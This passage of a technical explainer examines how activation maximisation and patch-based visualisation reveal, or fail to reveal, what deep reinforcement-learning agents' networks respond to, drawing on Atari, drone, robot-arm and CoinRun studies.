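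The accompanying p-values need more care because they treat every filter as an independent observation. For first-layer entropy, Dai and colleagues report 5.71 × 10⁻²⁷, the probability of a gap at least that large if the filters were independent and randomisation made no difference. They counted two-dimensional filters, so a first-layer filter with three colour channels counts as three. If the filter numbers match those of Rusu and colleagues, each side has 16 × 3 × 20 = 960, which fits the reported p-value. But filters within one agent aren't independent, because they learned together from the same experience. The independent units are the 20 agents on each side, and those are divided between two robots and two kinds of input. Dai and colleagues also looked at other statistics and found no consistent trend across layers. A weak result such as the first-layer difference in weight size, with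 p = 0.014, could therefore easily be due to chance and selection.

In the second layer, the difference in entropy is less than a fifth of that in the first, although the synthetic images changed from plain colours to a ringed ball. Entropy is measured separately for each 5×5 grid of weights, which connects one first-layer channel to one second-layer channel. A second-layer filter has 16 such grids, and its synthetic image depends on all of them together and on the first-layer filters that feed them. A filter could come to respond most strongly to a ringed ball by combining different first-layer channels, or because those channels changed, without any of its grids becoming more orderly. The entropy result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the second-layer images.

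The larger difference in the second layer is in the size of the weights, which is unlikely to be visible in the synthetic images. Doubling all of a filter's weights doubles its response to every image, before the bias and the rectifier are applied, and also doubles the gradient. The search divides the gradient by its length, which removes the factor of two, so apart from any effect of the bias, it takes the same steps and produces the same image.

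## What does it show about policy and value outputs?

The clearest images for policy and value outputs come from a simulated drone with three actions. One image from an Atari agent is partly readable, and those from robot-arm agents are mostly uninterpretable. All of this work dates from 2018 and 2019. Even when the output is known, the image is easy to misread, because a logit, a probability, a Q-value and the probability of a particular return are different quantities.

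### Logits and probabilities

The last layer of a policy network usually gives one logit z for each action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a|x) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

If the logits for "left", "forward" and "right" are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding 5 to all three logits doesn't change these probabilities, so an image can greatly raise the logit for "left" without making the agent more likely to go left. If a large object close to the camera raises all three logits, it may well appear in the images for all three actions.

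Training doesn't remove this shared part. Policy-gradient algorithms compute their updates from the probabilities, so nothing in policy training discourages a shift common to all the logits.

Maximising the probability avoids this problem, but then the other actions affect the image too. The gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla_x \log \pi(a|x) = (1-\pi_a)\,\nabla_x z_a - \sum_{b \neq a} \pi_b\, \nabla_x z_b$$

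In the example, this is 0.335 times the gradient for "left", minus 0.245 times the gradient for "forward", minus 0.090 times the gradient for "right". The two subtracted weights add up to the weight on "left", and most of that total is on "forward", the second most likely action.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* maximised the unnormalised scores of its image classes to keep each search on a single class. Maximising probabilities instead gave less striking pictures. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) found a similar difference in maps of which pixels influence a classifier. The maps for similar classes, such as breeds of dog, looked alike when computed before the softmax but rather different when computed after it, even when the top three classes were all kinds of elephant.

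An agent's behaviour depends on how its actions compare, so an action's probability is often a more relevant target than its logit. The logit is more useful for finding what counts as evidence for that action, provided the same image doesn't raise the other logits just as much.

### A drone that collects cubes

Luo and colleagues maximised action probabilities. Their drone flies in Microsoft's AirSim simulator and chooses each action at random, weighted by the three probabilities. After each episode, the training algorithm, REINFORCE, raises the probability of the actions that led to a cube.

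They examined a well-trained policy, a barely trained one and a faulty one that went only forward or right and avoided cubes on the left. The faulty policy's image for "right" showed something blocking the view on the right, as it should. Its image for "left" showed only a small response to an obstruction on the left, which the "forward" action overrode. Luo and colleagues blame a learning rate that was too high. They say the drone succeeded early with "forward" and "right", and large updates then eliminated "left" before the drone had tried it enough. Lowering the learning rate fixed the problem.

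Results from two other methods were consistent with the images. A map that grouped similar observations and coloured them by action contained no "left". Saliency maps showed no reaction by the network to a cube on the left, and most weight on the horizon. But anyone watching this drone could see that it never turned left, so the images confirmed a known fault. The images also hint that the network still linked an obstruction on the left with turning left.

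Even that hint is uncertain. The slope of a probability π with respect to its own logit is π(1 − π), which is 0.25 when π is 0.5 and about 0.001 when π is 0.001. With plain gradient steps, the search for a suppressed action with probability 0.001 therefore starts about 250 times more slowly than the search for one with probability 0.5. Luo and colleagues describe their search only as gradient ascent, so a faint image for "left" may mean that the network responds weakly to the left side or that the search hardly moved. Maximising the log-probability would avoid the slow start, because its gradient doesn't shrink when the probability is small.

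### Values and Q-values

A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. Some networks compute the two parts separately. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the layers after the convolutions into two streams, one for the value V and one for the advantage A of each action, and combined them as

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big( A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a'} A(s,a') \Big)$$

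where |𝒜| is the number of actions. Among the Atari Zoo's algorithms, Ape-X uses this design.

An image that maximises Q for one action may mostly show what raises V. In Seaquest, Wang and colleagues found that the average state value for an agent trained with double DQN was about 15, but the best action was only about 0.04 better than the second best. A 0.3% change in state value is therefore as large as the difference between the two leading actions. That agent's network had a single stream, so the problem also affects ordinary Q-networks. The agent may still distinguish "fire" from "move left" well even if the images for the two actions look the same.

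In a dueling network, one can leave V out by maximising the bracketed term instead. V itself equals the average of the Q-values over all actions, because the formula subtracts the mean advantage. For example, three actions with Q-values of 15.00, 14.96 and 14.92 give a V of 14.96, although the agent would take the best action and so expects 15.00. An image that maximises V therefore also depends on actions the agent would never choose.

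The value and advantage streams can depend on different parts of the screen. Wang and colleagues computed saliency maps for Enduro, a racing game. The value stream was sensitive to the score and to the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream was sensitive to the car immediately in front when there was one, and to very little when the road ahead was empty. These maps cover only two moments of play, but they suggest that synthetic images for V would show distant traffic and perhaps score digits, while those for an advantage would show a car close ahead.

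The score accompanies success without causing it. Luo and colleagues describe a similar case in an image classifier, where the synthetic image for "saxophone" also contained the outline of a man. A value image can show such a feature as clearly as one that matters in the game.

### Rainbow's return levels

Rainbow's distribution over returns comes from C51, a method from *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that divides the range of returns into N evenly spaced levels:

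$$z_i = V_{\min} + i\,\frac{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}{N-1}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, N-1$$

For each action, the network produces N logits, and a softmax turns them into the probabilities of the levels. The Q-value is the average level, weighted by probability, a definition that *ES-C51* (2025), a recent variant of the method, still uses:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i z_i\, p_i(s,a)$$

*Rainbow* (2017) combined several improvements to DQN, including the dueling design. The Atari Zoo's Rainbow agents use the simplified version from *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), which leaves out the dueling design but keeps the return levels. There are 51 levels, spaced 0.4 apart from −10 to 10. The first output is for the first action and the lowest level, −10.

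Such and colleagues synthesised an image for the first output of one Rainbow agent and one DQN agent in Seaquest. The Rainbow image, which they note in effect maximises the probability of a low reward, seemed to show the location of the submarine and the seabed. The DQN image was not interpretable, whether they maximised or minimised the Q-values.

It is tempting to conclude that Rainbow had learned clearer features than DQN. But the two images have different targets, and each comes from a single run. Minimising a Q-value is the closest DQN equivalent to maximising a low return, and since that failed too, the direction of the search can't be the whole explanation. A fairer comparison would maximise the Q-value in both agents. For Rainbow, the gradient of Q with respect to the logit of level i is

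$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \theta_i} = p_i\,(z_i - Q)$$

The search then raises the logits of levels above the current estimate and lowers those below it, with the most weight on levels to which the network assigns high probability.

Even the reading of the Rainbow image as a low-reward scene is doubtful. Seaquest never takes points away, so a return of −10 never occurs, and training pushes the probability of that level towards zero in every situation. An image that raises this output therefore need not resemble situations in which the agent does badly. The output also has almost no influence on what the agent does. With a probability of 0.0001 and a Q-value of 5, the formula gives a gradient of −0.0015, compared with 0.2 for a level at 6 with a probability of 0.2. The image is better evidence that earlier layers represent the submarine and the seabed than that the agent associates them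 with a poor return.

### Robot arms

Dai and colleagues synthesised images for the value output and for some of the policy outputs. Their policy has a separate softmax over five settings for each direction of gripper movement (Fetch) or each joint (Jaco), so a Fetch agent has 15 policy outputs and a Jaco agent has 30. They chose the output for the largest positive movement from each softmax, which gives three policy images per Fetch agent and six per Jaco agent. Maximising one of these probabilities lowers the other four in the same softmax but doesn't directly constrain the other softmaxes.

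The images have structure across the whole picture, but Dai and colleagues found it largely uninterpretable. The images differ mainly in colour. Red dominates those of the Fetch agents trained without domain randomisation, and those of the agents trained with it have a wider range of colours. The Jaco agents follow the same trend with one exception. For the agent trained without randomisation or joint readings, purple and green maximise the value output, which Dai and colleagues describe as a constant shift in hue from the usual red and blue.

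The ball is red, so it is reasonable for red to appear in the value image, but this explains little about the value estimate because the ball is in view in nearly every training image, whether or not the arm is close to success. The only reward is 1 for reaching the ball, so an agent that gets there within 20 steps has a return of at least 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. A successful agent's true values therefore lie between roughly 0.83 and 1, and depend mainly on the distance from the gripper to the ball. A value image that captured this would show the gripper beside the ball.

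The same arithmetic provides an easy check. No real situation in this task can be worth more than 1, so if the network's estimate for the synthetic image is 3, no real state could have that value, however natural the image looks.

The policy images for the Fetch agent trained with randomisation but without joint readings show that only the first and third movement outputs responded to strong visual patterns. Dai and colleagues suggest that these outputs correspond to the rotating base and the elbow, the most important joints for reaching. But they also describe the agent as moving the gripper in the x, y and z directions, not controlling those joints individually. If the outputs follow that order, the images would suggest that vision matters for x and z but not for y. That is hard to reconcile with an agent that finds a ball almost anywhere on a table in 98% of tests.

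The drone's images may be easier to read than the robot's because the drone's camera moves with it. When a cube is on the left of the picture, the drone should always turn left. The robot's camera is fixed, so the correct movement depends on where the ball is relative to the gripper. For example, the gripper should move right when it is at the left edge and the ball is in the middle, and also when it is in the middle and the ball is at the right edge. No single picture represents all these cases, and the search may mix several of them.

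### Joint readings and memory

For the robot-arm agents, the synthetic image also depends on the values at which the search holds the memory h and, in some agents, the joint readings p (30 numbers for Fetch and 18 for Jaco):

$$x^*(p_0, h_0) = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x, p_0, h_0) - R(x) \,\big]$$

Dai and colleagues used zeros for both. The choice of p₀ can affect the result because the image and the joint readings don't contribute separately to the output. The network feeds both into a fully connected layer, whose units are inactive when their total input is negative. Suppose the image can add between 0 and 3 to a unit's input. A strong enough pattern activates the unit if the joint readings add −1, but no image can activate it if they add −4, and the pattern it detects will then be missing from the synthetic image.

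Setting the joint readings to zero specifies a particular arm position, which may be rare or even impossible, and the arm in the picture doesn't have to match it. This matters most for the Jaco agent trained with randomisation and joint readings. When Dai and colleagues made the robot invisible, agents trained in this condition still reached the ball in 92% of tests, compared with at most about 2% in the other seven conditions, so they can locate the arm from the joint readings alone. A policy image for such an agent shows a scene that favours a movement when the readings are all zero, and a different arm position could produce a different image.

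The memory layer is a long short-term memory (LSTM), which updates its stored contents c at each time step:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Here g holds new information, i controls how much of it enters, and f controls how much of the old contents remains. The symbol ⊙ means elementwise multiplication. If the old contents are zero, f has no effect on the output and receives no gradient. The synthetic image therefore can't show features that only affect whether the agent keeps or discards what it remembers.

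When Dai and colleagues tested how much their agents rely on memory, they held the memory at its average value from normal operation instead of setting it to zero. They warned that zeros could take the network well outside its usual range of inputs, because it may use the memory as a constant offset. The same concern applies to their output images. Using zeros there is reasonably defensible, because recurrent agents commonly start each episode with an empty memory. If these agents did, the images correspond to the first frame of an episode, but not to the middle of a reach.

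The memory test shows which agents this affects most:

| Robot | Randomisation | Joint readings | Success, normal memory | Success, constant memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | No | No | 100% | 99% |
| Fetch | No | Yes | 100% | 99% |
| Fetch | Yes | No | 98% | 66% |
| Fetch | Yes | Yes | 100% | 84% |
| Jaco | No | No | 100% | 92% |
| Jaco | No | Yes | 100% | 94% |
| Jaco | Yes | No | 65% | 42% |
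| Jaco | Yes | Yes | 99% | 75% |

Agents trained with randomisation lost between 16 and 33 percentage points, while the others lost at most 8. An empty memory therefore restricts the randomised agents more, which may explain some of the difference in colour between the two groups' output images.

A simple improvement would be to record joint readings and memory contents during real episodes and repeat the search with several of these pairs. If red dominated the value image for all of them, the result would not depend on one arbitrary setting. One could also maximise the average response over the pairs, but a single image would hide any differences between the start and end of a reach.

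## Why do the images look unlike anything the agent has seen?

The network is trained only on observations the agent encounters, but activation maximisation searches all possible images, so it tends to end at one unlike anything the agent saw in training. Rupprecht and colleagues found this with a DQN agent in 2019, and another team found it in 2020 with an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game. The two teams explained it differently, and the evidence so far doesn't fully distinguish between their explanations.

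### What training leaves unchanged

Take a first-layer unit with weights w and suppose, for simplicity, that it takes input from the whole screen. Plain gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_n \delta_n x_n$$

Here xₙ is an observation, δₙ measures how strongly the training error depends on the unit's response to that observation, and η is the learning rate. Every change to the unit's weights is a weighted sum of observations. If a pixel is black in every frame the agent sees, its value is zero in every xₙ, so its weight keeps the random value it had before training.

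The same holds for patterns of pixels. Any image x is the sum of a part x∥, which one can build by adding and subtracting observations, and a part x⊥, which is perpendicular to all of them. After training, the unit's response (apart from a constant) is

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot x_\parallel + w_0 \cdot x_\perp$$

where w₀ stands for the initial random weights. For an observation from training, x⊥ is zero, so the last term has no effect on the agent's play and nothing in training reduces it. Activation maximisation follows the full gradient w, which still contains the leftover random part, and adds that part to the image.

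Real networks complicate this argument. A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere on the screen, so a pattern must be missing from every patch to leave no trace in them. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradually removes the leftover initial weights. In deeper layers, the argument applies to the activations a unit receives instead of to pixels.

### A ball and 28,220 other pixels

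A constructed example shows how much the leftover weights can matter. Suppose a unit detects the ball in Pong at one particular place, using the 28,224 inputs of the standard Atari network. The four pixels where the ball appears each have a weight of 1, and the other 28,220 each have a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, chosen at random. That size is realistic because a common way of choosing initial weights would give them a typical size of 1/√28,224, or about 0.006.

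In the game, this unit is a good ball detector. When the four pixels change from black to white, the response rises by 4. A paddle that covers 20 of the other pixels can change the response by at most 0.2.

Suppose activation maximisation starts from a mid-grey image and can set every pixel anywhere between 0 and 1. The four ball pixels turn white and add 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the response. The other 28,220 pixels turn white or black, depending on the sign of their weights, and together add 28,220 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 141. Even measured from a black image, the ball could add only 4. The result is black-and-white static in which the ball is four of about 14,000 white pixels.

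Testing the unit on random static wouldn't reveal how strongly it can respond. If every pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, the small contributions mostly cancel and typically change the response by only about 0.5. The search reaches 141 because it sets each pixel to 1 if its weight is positive and to 0 if its weight is negative.

A limit on the total change gives a different picture. Suppose the change to the image may have only a small length ρ, measured as the square root of the summed squares (the L2 norm). The best change is then proportional to the weights, and each pixel's share of the gain is proportional to its squared weight. The ball's share is

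$$\frac{4 \times 1^2}{4 \times 1^2 + 28{,}220 \times 0.01^2} = \frac{4}{6.82} \approx 59\%$$

With ρ = 1, the ball pixels rise from 0.50 to 0.88. The other pixels change by less than 0.004, which is less than one step on a scale of 256 greys. The image shows a bright ball on a plain grey background.

An L1 penalty can produce an even better-looking picture. If the penalty subtracts 0.05 from the objective for each unit of brightness, whitening a ball pixel still raises the objective, but whitening any other pixel lowers it. The search then produces a white ball on black, much like a real Pong screen. With a penalty of 0.005, half of the background turns white and the static reappears. Someone tuning the penalty by eye would choose 0.05, although the unit's weights are the same in both cases.

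Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) prove a related result in *Don't trust your eyes*. Knowing the images that give a unit's highest and lowest responses, and the two responses themselves, isn't enough to predict whether the response to a new image will be closer to the highest or the lowest. This holds for a general neural network, and even for a weighted sum of two or more pixels plus a constant. In the Pong example, one could swap the weight of a ball pixel with that of any other pixel whose weight is positive. The unit would detect something else, but the two extreme images and their responses would stay the same. The theorem assumes no further knowledge, so someone who knows the game could still guess correctly.

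*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses the same arithmetic to explain why tiny changes can make a classifier fail. A linear model with enough inputs can add up many imperceptible changes into a large change in its output. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues that adversarial examples exist when the boundary between classes lies close to the data, and that the number of inputs is not the cause.

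The Pong example partly supports the objection. Doubling the resolution in both directions gives 112,896 inputs, of which the ball covers 16. With the same weights, the ball adds 8 and the background adds 564, so the background still contributes about 70 times as much. The imbalance depends on how much weight the unit puts on pixels that hardly vary in the game.

### Fooling images

Researchers found this problem in image classifiers several years before anyone reported it in agents. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a classifier would assign to a chosen class with high confidence. They had hoped for recognisable pictures but got images that look like static or abstract patterns to a person, which they called fooling images.

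Most of their searches used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps the best one for each class. In fewer than 50 rounds, it produced static that a network trained to read handwritten digits classified with 99.99% confidence. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across its 1,000 classes was about 22%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. Images built from regular, often repeating shapes reached a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds.

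Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent on a class probability, which is activation maximisation of an output. This produced mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Regularisation made the images easier to recognise and lowered the confidence slightly.

One explanation is that a classifier only learns boundaries between classes. These boundaries divide the whole space of images, so the region for "lion" can be far larger than the part of it that contains photographs of lions. An image deep inside that region can get a very high score without looking like a lion. A policy network divides the same kind of space among actions, so the explanation also applies to agents.

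Leftover random weights can't fully explain these images. Nguyen and colleagues showed their patterned images to a second network with the same design and training data but different initial weights. For the photograph classifiers, both networks gave the same top label to about 64% of the images, far more than chance would produce with 1,000 classes. The patterns must therefore contain something that both networks learned from the data.

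*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion about small adversarial changes. Its experiments suggest that these changes contain features of a class in the real data that also help to classify new images. An unreadable synthetic image may therefore contain something the network uses, in a form that a person doesn't recognise.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training networks on their own fooling images, which they labelled as an extra class. This cut the photograph classifier's median confidence in new fooling images from 88% to 12%. It didn't help the digit classifier, even after 15 rounds of retraining. The researchers suspect that patterned images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. If so, Atari agents may be more like the digit classifier, because a Pong screen is also made of a few plain shapes.

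### The failure with a DQN agent

Rupprecht and colleagues first tried ordinary activation maximisation with a scheme based on Sobolev gradients, which favour smooth changes to the image. They then tried total variation, blur, jitter, rotation, scaling and cropping, with similarly bad results. The search produced fooling images, which gave the target action a high score but were far from any state of the game. The researchers therefore trained a generator to produce game-like images and searched only among its outputs.

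The evidence for the failure is a visual comparison for a DQN agent, with no measurement of how far the images are from real frames. It is consistent with the work of Such and colleagues, who got partly readable images from a DQN agent's convolutional filters with little more than jitter but couldn't interpret the image for its output either. A single third-layer unit depends on 4 × 36 × 36 = 5,184 inputs, while an output depends on all 28,224, so the search has many more ways to produce an unrealistic image. The agents' training may also matter. Rupprecht and colleagues trained their Atari agents for two million steps, whereas Such and colleagues' agent came from a public release of fully trained models.

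### The failure with a CoinRun agent

In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level, avoids enemies, buzzsaws and lava, and collects a coin at the end. The game generates each level at random but draws the objects from a small set of pictures. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin, so its value output estimates the probability of reaching the coin, discounted slightly for delay.

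The researchers designed the agent's network to be easy to interpret. It takes one 64×64 colour image and has no memory. The game draws two small squares in the top left corner of the image, and their shades show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed, so the network can get the speed from a single frame. The network has five convolutional layers, followed by fully connected layers that lead to nine action logits and one value. After about two billion time steps of training with PPO, the agent failed only about one level in 200.

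Two design choices should have helped activation maximisation. The layers that shrink the image use non-overlapping blocks, which avoids one source of grid patterns in the gradient. They also combine the values in each block by taking the root of the summed squares instead of the maximum, which makes the gradient change more smoothly. Grid patterns and abrupt changes in the gradient are therefore less likely explanations here than in the robot-arm agents of Dai and colleagues.

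The team compared the agent with GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on photographs. For the first layer, the synthetic images of the two networks were comparable. For an intermediate layer, the classifier's images had recognisable structure, and the agent's were featureless clouds of colour. The team then tried the following:

- **More jitter and less jitter.** The original search shifted the image by up to 2 pixels for the first layer and up to 8 for the intermediate layer. The team considered rotation and scaling less suitable, because CoinRun's view never rotates or changes size.
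- **A penalty on extreme colours.** The clouds often contained pure colours such as red, cyan or white near the middle. An L2 penalty on the first layer's activations made these areas smaller but didn't otherwise help.
- **Other targets.** Instead of one channel, the team maximised combinations of channels that tend to be active together. They also tried "caricatures", in which the search exaggerates the activations of a real reference image.
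- **More varied training images.** They retrained the agent with randomly generated pictures for the game's objects. They also added noise to the observations, both independently for each pixel and in patches.
- **Adversarial training.** This trains the network on inputs altered to mislead it. The team tried it only briefly.

None of these noticeably improved the images. The retraining experiments are the most informative because they changed the network itself. The failure of the caricatures is also striking, because their target activations came from a real frame and so were certainly possible in the game.

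### Simple features or visual shortcuts?

Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that the agent's features are not complex enough to rebuild a meaningful frame. A classifier that recognises dogs probably uses fur, eyes and ears, so raising its "dog" score can make all of these appear in the image. An agent that plays Pong needs the positions of the ball and the paddles. If its network doesn't represent the score or the border of the court, no search on that network will make them appear.

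The CoinRun team attributed the strange images to visual shortcuts the agent had learned. Playing CoinRun well takes little visual ability, because a small arrangement of coloured pixels is enough to tell a coin from a buzzsaw. Such a shortcut works on the narrow range of images in the game but behaves unpredictably outside that range, where most of the search takes place.

Some behaviour of the CoinRun agent fits this account. In one frame, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to be next to a wall, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98%, apparently because the network mistook the shape for a coin. In another, the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. Each error lasted one time step. The team found these cases by searching for errors, so the cases show that such shortcuts exist but not how common they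 are.

Real image patches from the game are also evidence that simple features don't fully explain the synthetic images. Several channels in the intermediate layer respond to coins, buzzsaws or the edges of platforms, so the layer does distinguish objects, yet its synthetic images were still clouds. However, a network can distinguish a coin without representing its full appearance. A detector for four yellow pixels, for example, is both a simple feature and a shortcut, so the two explanations overlap.

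These explanations predict different results in some experiments. One could take a real frame, record all the activations in a layer and search for a new image that reproduces them. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this kind of search with classifiers. If the new image resembles the original frame, the layer has kept enough detail, so its features aren't too simple. If it doesn't, the features may be too simple, or shortcuts may have let a strange image reproduce the right activations.

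A check by Geirhos and colleagues would help with the ambiguous case. It tests whether a synthetic image activates the same units as real images do as it passes through the network. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. They tested images synthesised for the outputs of Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet). The similarity between a synthetic image and photographs of its own class was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A synthetic cat and a real cat therefore produce a similar output mostly through different units.

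For an agent, one could compare the early channels activated by the synthetic image for "jump" with those activated by frames in which the agent was almost certain to jump, using frames with other actions as the baseline. If the channels are the same, the synthetic image probably looks strange because the network ignores the missing details. If they differ, the search has found a route through the network that the agent doesn't use in play, as the shortcut explanation predicts. The check needs only recorded frames and the trained network.

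Training on a visually harder game would be less useful for telling the two explanations apart. It should produce richer features and make crude shortcuts fail, so we would expect clearer images under either explanation.

### The diversity hypothesis

The CoinRun team proposed a more general idea, the diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops interpretable features when its training data are varied enough, and not otherwise. The variety has to be at the same level as the features, for example in whole objects or in small visual patterns. CoinRun varies the layout of objects but not their appearance. Accordingly, the team found interpretable features in the third of the five convolutional layers, where the network locates objects. Features in earlier layers seemed to be mostly memorised colour patterns, and those in later layers were mixtures of objects that the team couldn't separate.

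The reasoning is that a network has to learn general features only if memorising doesn't work, and an agent trained on few levels can succeed by memorising them. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained until the end of each level, and the features behind its value estimate focused on irrelevant background objects.

To test the hypothesis, the team trained agents on different numbers of levels, two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features per agent. They asked how consistently a feature focused on the same kind of object, and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The averages below come from the team's published figures:

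| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The overall rise in interpretability is large, but individual scores vary a lot. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Without the 52.5% score, the average for 100 levels would be 9% instead of 20%. As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 1,000, agents also became better at new levels, but their features did not become clearly more interpretable.

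The researchers weren't told how many levels each agent had trained on, but they weren't fully blind, because a smooth graph of the value estimate suggests a small number. They also stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. The scoring criteria create part of the link between interpretability and performance on new levels, because a feature that depends on the background counted as less interpretable, and relying on the background also makes an agent fail on new levels. The team describes the results as primarily illustrative and the hypothesis as highly unproven.

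The test doesn't directly explain why activation maximisation failed. The researchers judged features using real patches and maps of each feature's effect on the value estimate, rather than synthetic images. And activation maximisation still produced clouds for the main CoinRun agent, even though that agent trained on an unlimited supply of levels and had interpretable features.

The team suggests that the early layers learned poor features because they had little variety to learn from, and that these features spoil the images for every later layer because the gradient has to pass through them. But retraining with randomly generated pictures for the objects should then have helped, and it didn't. The team responds that variety may need to be judged against what the task requires. If a small arrangement of pixels is still enough to identify a coin among many random pictures, the agent can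 still use that shortcut.

The results from Dai and colleagues' robot-arm agents fit this refinement. With domain randomisation, the agents could no longer find the ball just by looking for red, and the second-layer images became more like the ball. The comparison is only suggestive, because the robot-arm images were also smoothed more strongly and came from a different network.

Recent work on classifiers shows that varied training data isn't enough either. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) compared several methods on networks trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. On newer designs, such as a residual network and a vision transformer, established methods still produced repetitive patterns that were hard to interpret. One of them, MACO, fixes the strength of each spatial frequency to that of a typical photograph, so its images have a realistic mix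 of coarse and fine detail, but they still don't look like photographs.

Görgün and colleagues replace maximisation with a search for an image whose activations in several layers match the distribution for real reference images. This discourages repeating a pattern across the image, because repetition produces too many high activations. In their tests, including a study with human participants, the resulting images were easier to understand, although complex spatial arrangements remained difficult. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also describes older methods as failing to produce interpretable images for large residual networks.

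Activation maximisation therefore works on GoogLeNet but not on all classifiers. However, the CoinRun network was small and had no residual connections, so the method probably failed there for a different reason than it did on the large networks.

Activation maximisation is unreliable without regularisation, even on networks where regularisation works. *Probing the Probes* (2025) searched for images that match the direction in a network's activations for a concept such as "car" or "horse". Without regularisation, the search often produced fine patterns like those in adversarial examples. With the random transformations of Olah and colleagues, the images showed exaggerated features of the concepts. Jitter, one of those transformations, had made no noticeable difference for the CoinRun agent.

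## How does it compare with showing image patches the agent has seen?

Patch-based visualisation searches the agent's recorded observations, rather than all possible images, for patches that strongly activate a unit. For the CoinRun agent, these patches revealed what several channels detect where activation maximisation had failed. The patches all come from the game, but they can't show a situation the agent never met, and they don't separate what activates the unit from whatever else is in the picture.

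### From a response map to a patch

Such and colleagues built a patch finder into the Atari Zoo. For one convolutional filter, it works as follows:

1. Let the trained agent play, and record its observations.
2. Run each observation through the network and store the filter's response map.
3. Rank the maps by their single highest value.
4. For each of the top maps, note the row and column of that value.
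5. Work out the receptive field of the unit at that row and column.
6. Cut those pixels out of the observation, or draw a box around them.

Step 5 needs two numbers for each layer: the width r of the receptive field, and the distance j, in pixels, between the receptive fields of neighbouring units. For a layer whose filters are k wide and move s positions at a time,

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\, s_l$$

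starting from r₀ = j₀ = 1 for a single pixel. The standard Atari network then has these values, if it adds no padding at the borders:

| Layer | Filter width k | Stride s | Receptive field r | Distance j | Size of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 20×20 |
| Second | 4 | 2 | 20 | 8 | 9×9 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 36 | 8 | 7×7 |

For example, the third-layer unit at row 2, column 5 (counting from 0) has a receptive field that starts at pixel row 2 × 8 = 16 and pixel column 5 × 8 = 40, so the patch covers rows 16–51 and columns 40–75.

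Many implementations add padding, a border of zeros around each layer's input. With the common "same" padding, the unit at row 2, column 5 would instead cover rows 2–37 and columns 26–61. Overlooking the padding would therefore shift the extracted patch by 14 pixels both vertically and horizontally, and the object that activated the unit could lie outside it.

A third-layer patch covers 18% of the screen, so it usually contains much more than the unit responds to. The middle of the patch tends to matter most because, ignoring channels, a pixel in the centre can reach the unit by 16 routes through the layers, while a corner pixel has only one.

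Like a synthetic image, the patch has to include all four frames of the stack, or it can't show blinking or movement.

The Atari Zoo includes 2,500 timesteps of recorded play for each model, so one can search for patches without running the game. At four screen frames per timestep, each recording covers less than three minutes of play. Step 3 takes at most one patch from each observation, but consecutive observations are a fifteenth of a second apart and look almost the same, so the top patches can all come from one moment of play. Spacing out the observations avoids this.

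The same ranking works for fully connected units and outputs, but it returns whole frames because their receptive field is the whole screen. For a value output, these are the frames from which the network predicts the highest future reward. If the agent has memory, one can record its contents with each frame, so the response to that frame is the one that occurred in play. This avoids the arbitrary zeros that Dai and colleagues had to choose for their robot-arm agents.

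### Seaquest

Such and colleagues first noticed a submarine detector in a video that showed an Ape-X agent's activations next to the game. The brightest unit in the third convolutional layer followed the submarine around the screen. To check this, they ran the patch finder on that filter, and the patches it found contained the submarine.

A submarine somewhere in the patch would be weak evidence without the video. In a third-layer map, 25 of the 49 positions have receptive fields that include the centre of the screen, so their patches would include a submarine there whatever the filter detects. The video gives stronger evidence because it shows the peak moving with the submarine. It also includes ordinary moments, in which a strong response to a fish or a diver would have been visible. Such and colleagues found no comparable unit in the agents trained by evolutionary algorithms, whose activations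 seemed to be spread over more units.

The patch finder also located the possible landmark filter in the first layer of a Rainbow agent. This filter always responds most strongly at the same place on the screen. A synthetic image could show the pattern that activates the filter most, but not where that pattern occurs in the game. The filter applies the same weights everywhere, so unless padding makes the border different, the game must draw something at that place that activates the filter more than anything elsewhere on the screen. Such and colleagues report that some first-layer filters detect the edges of the screen.

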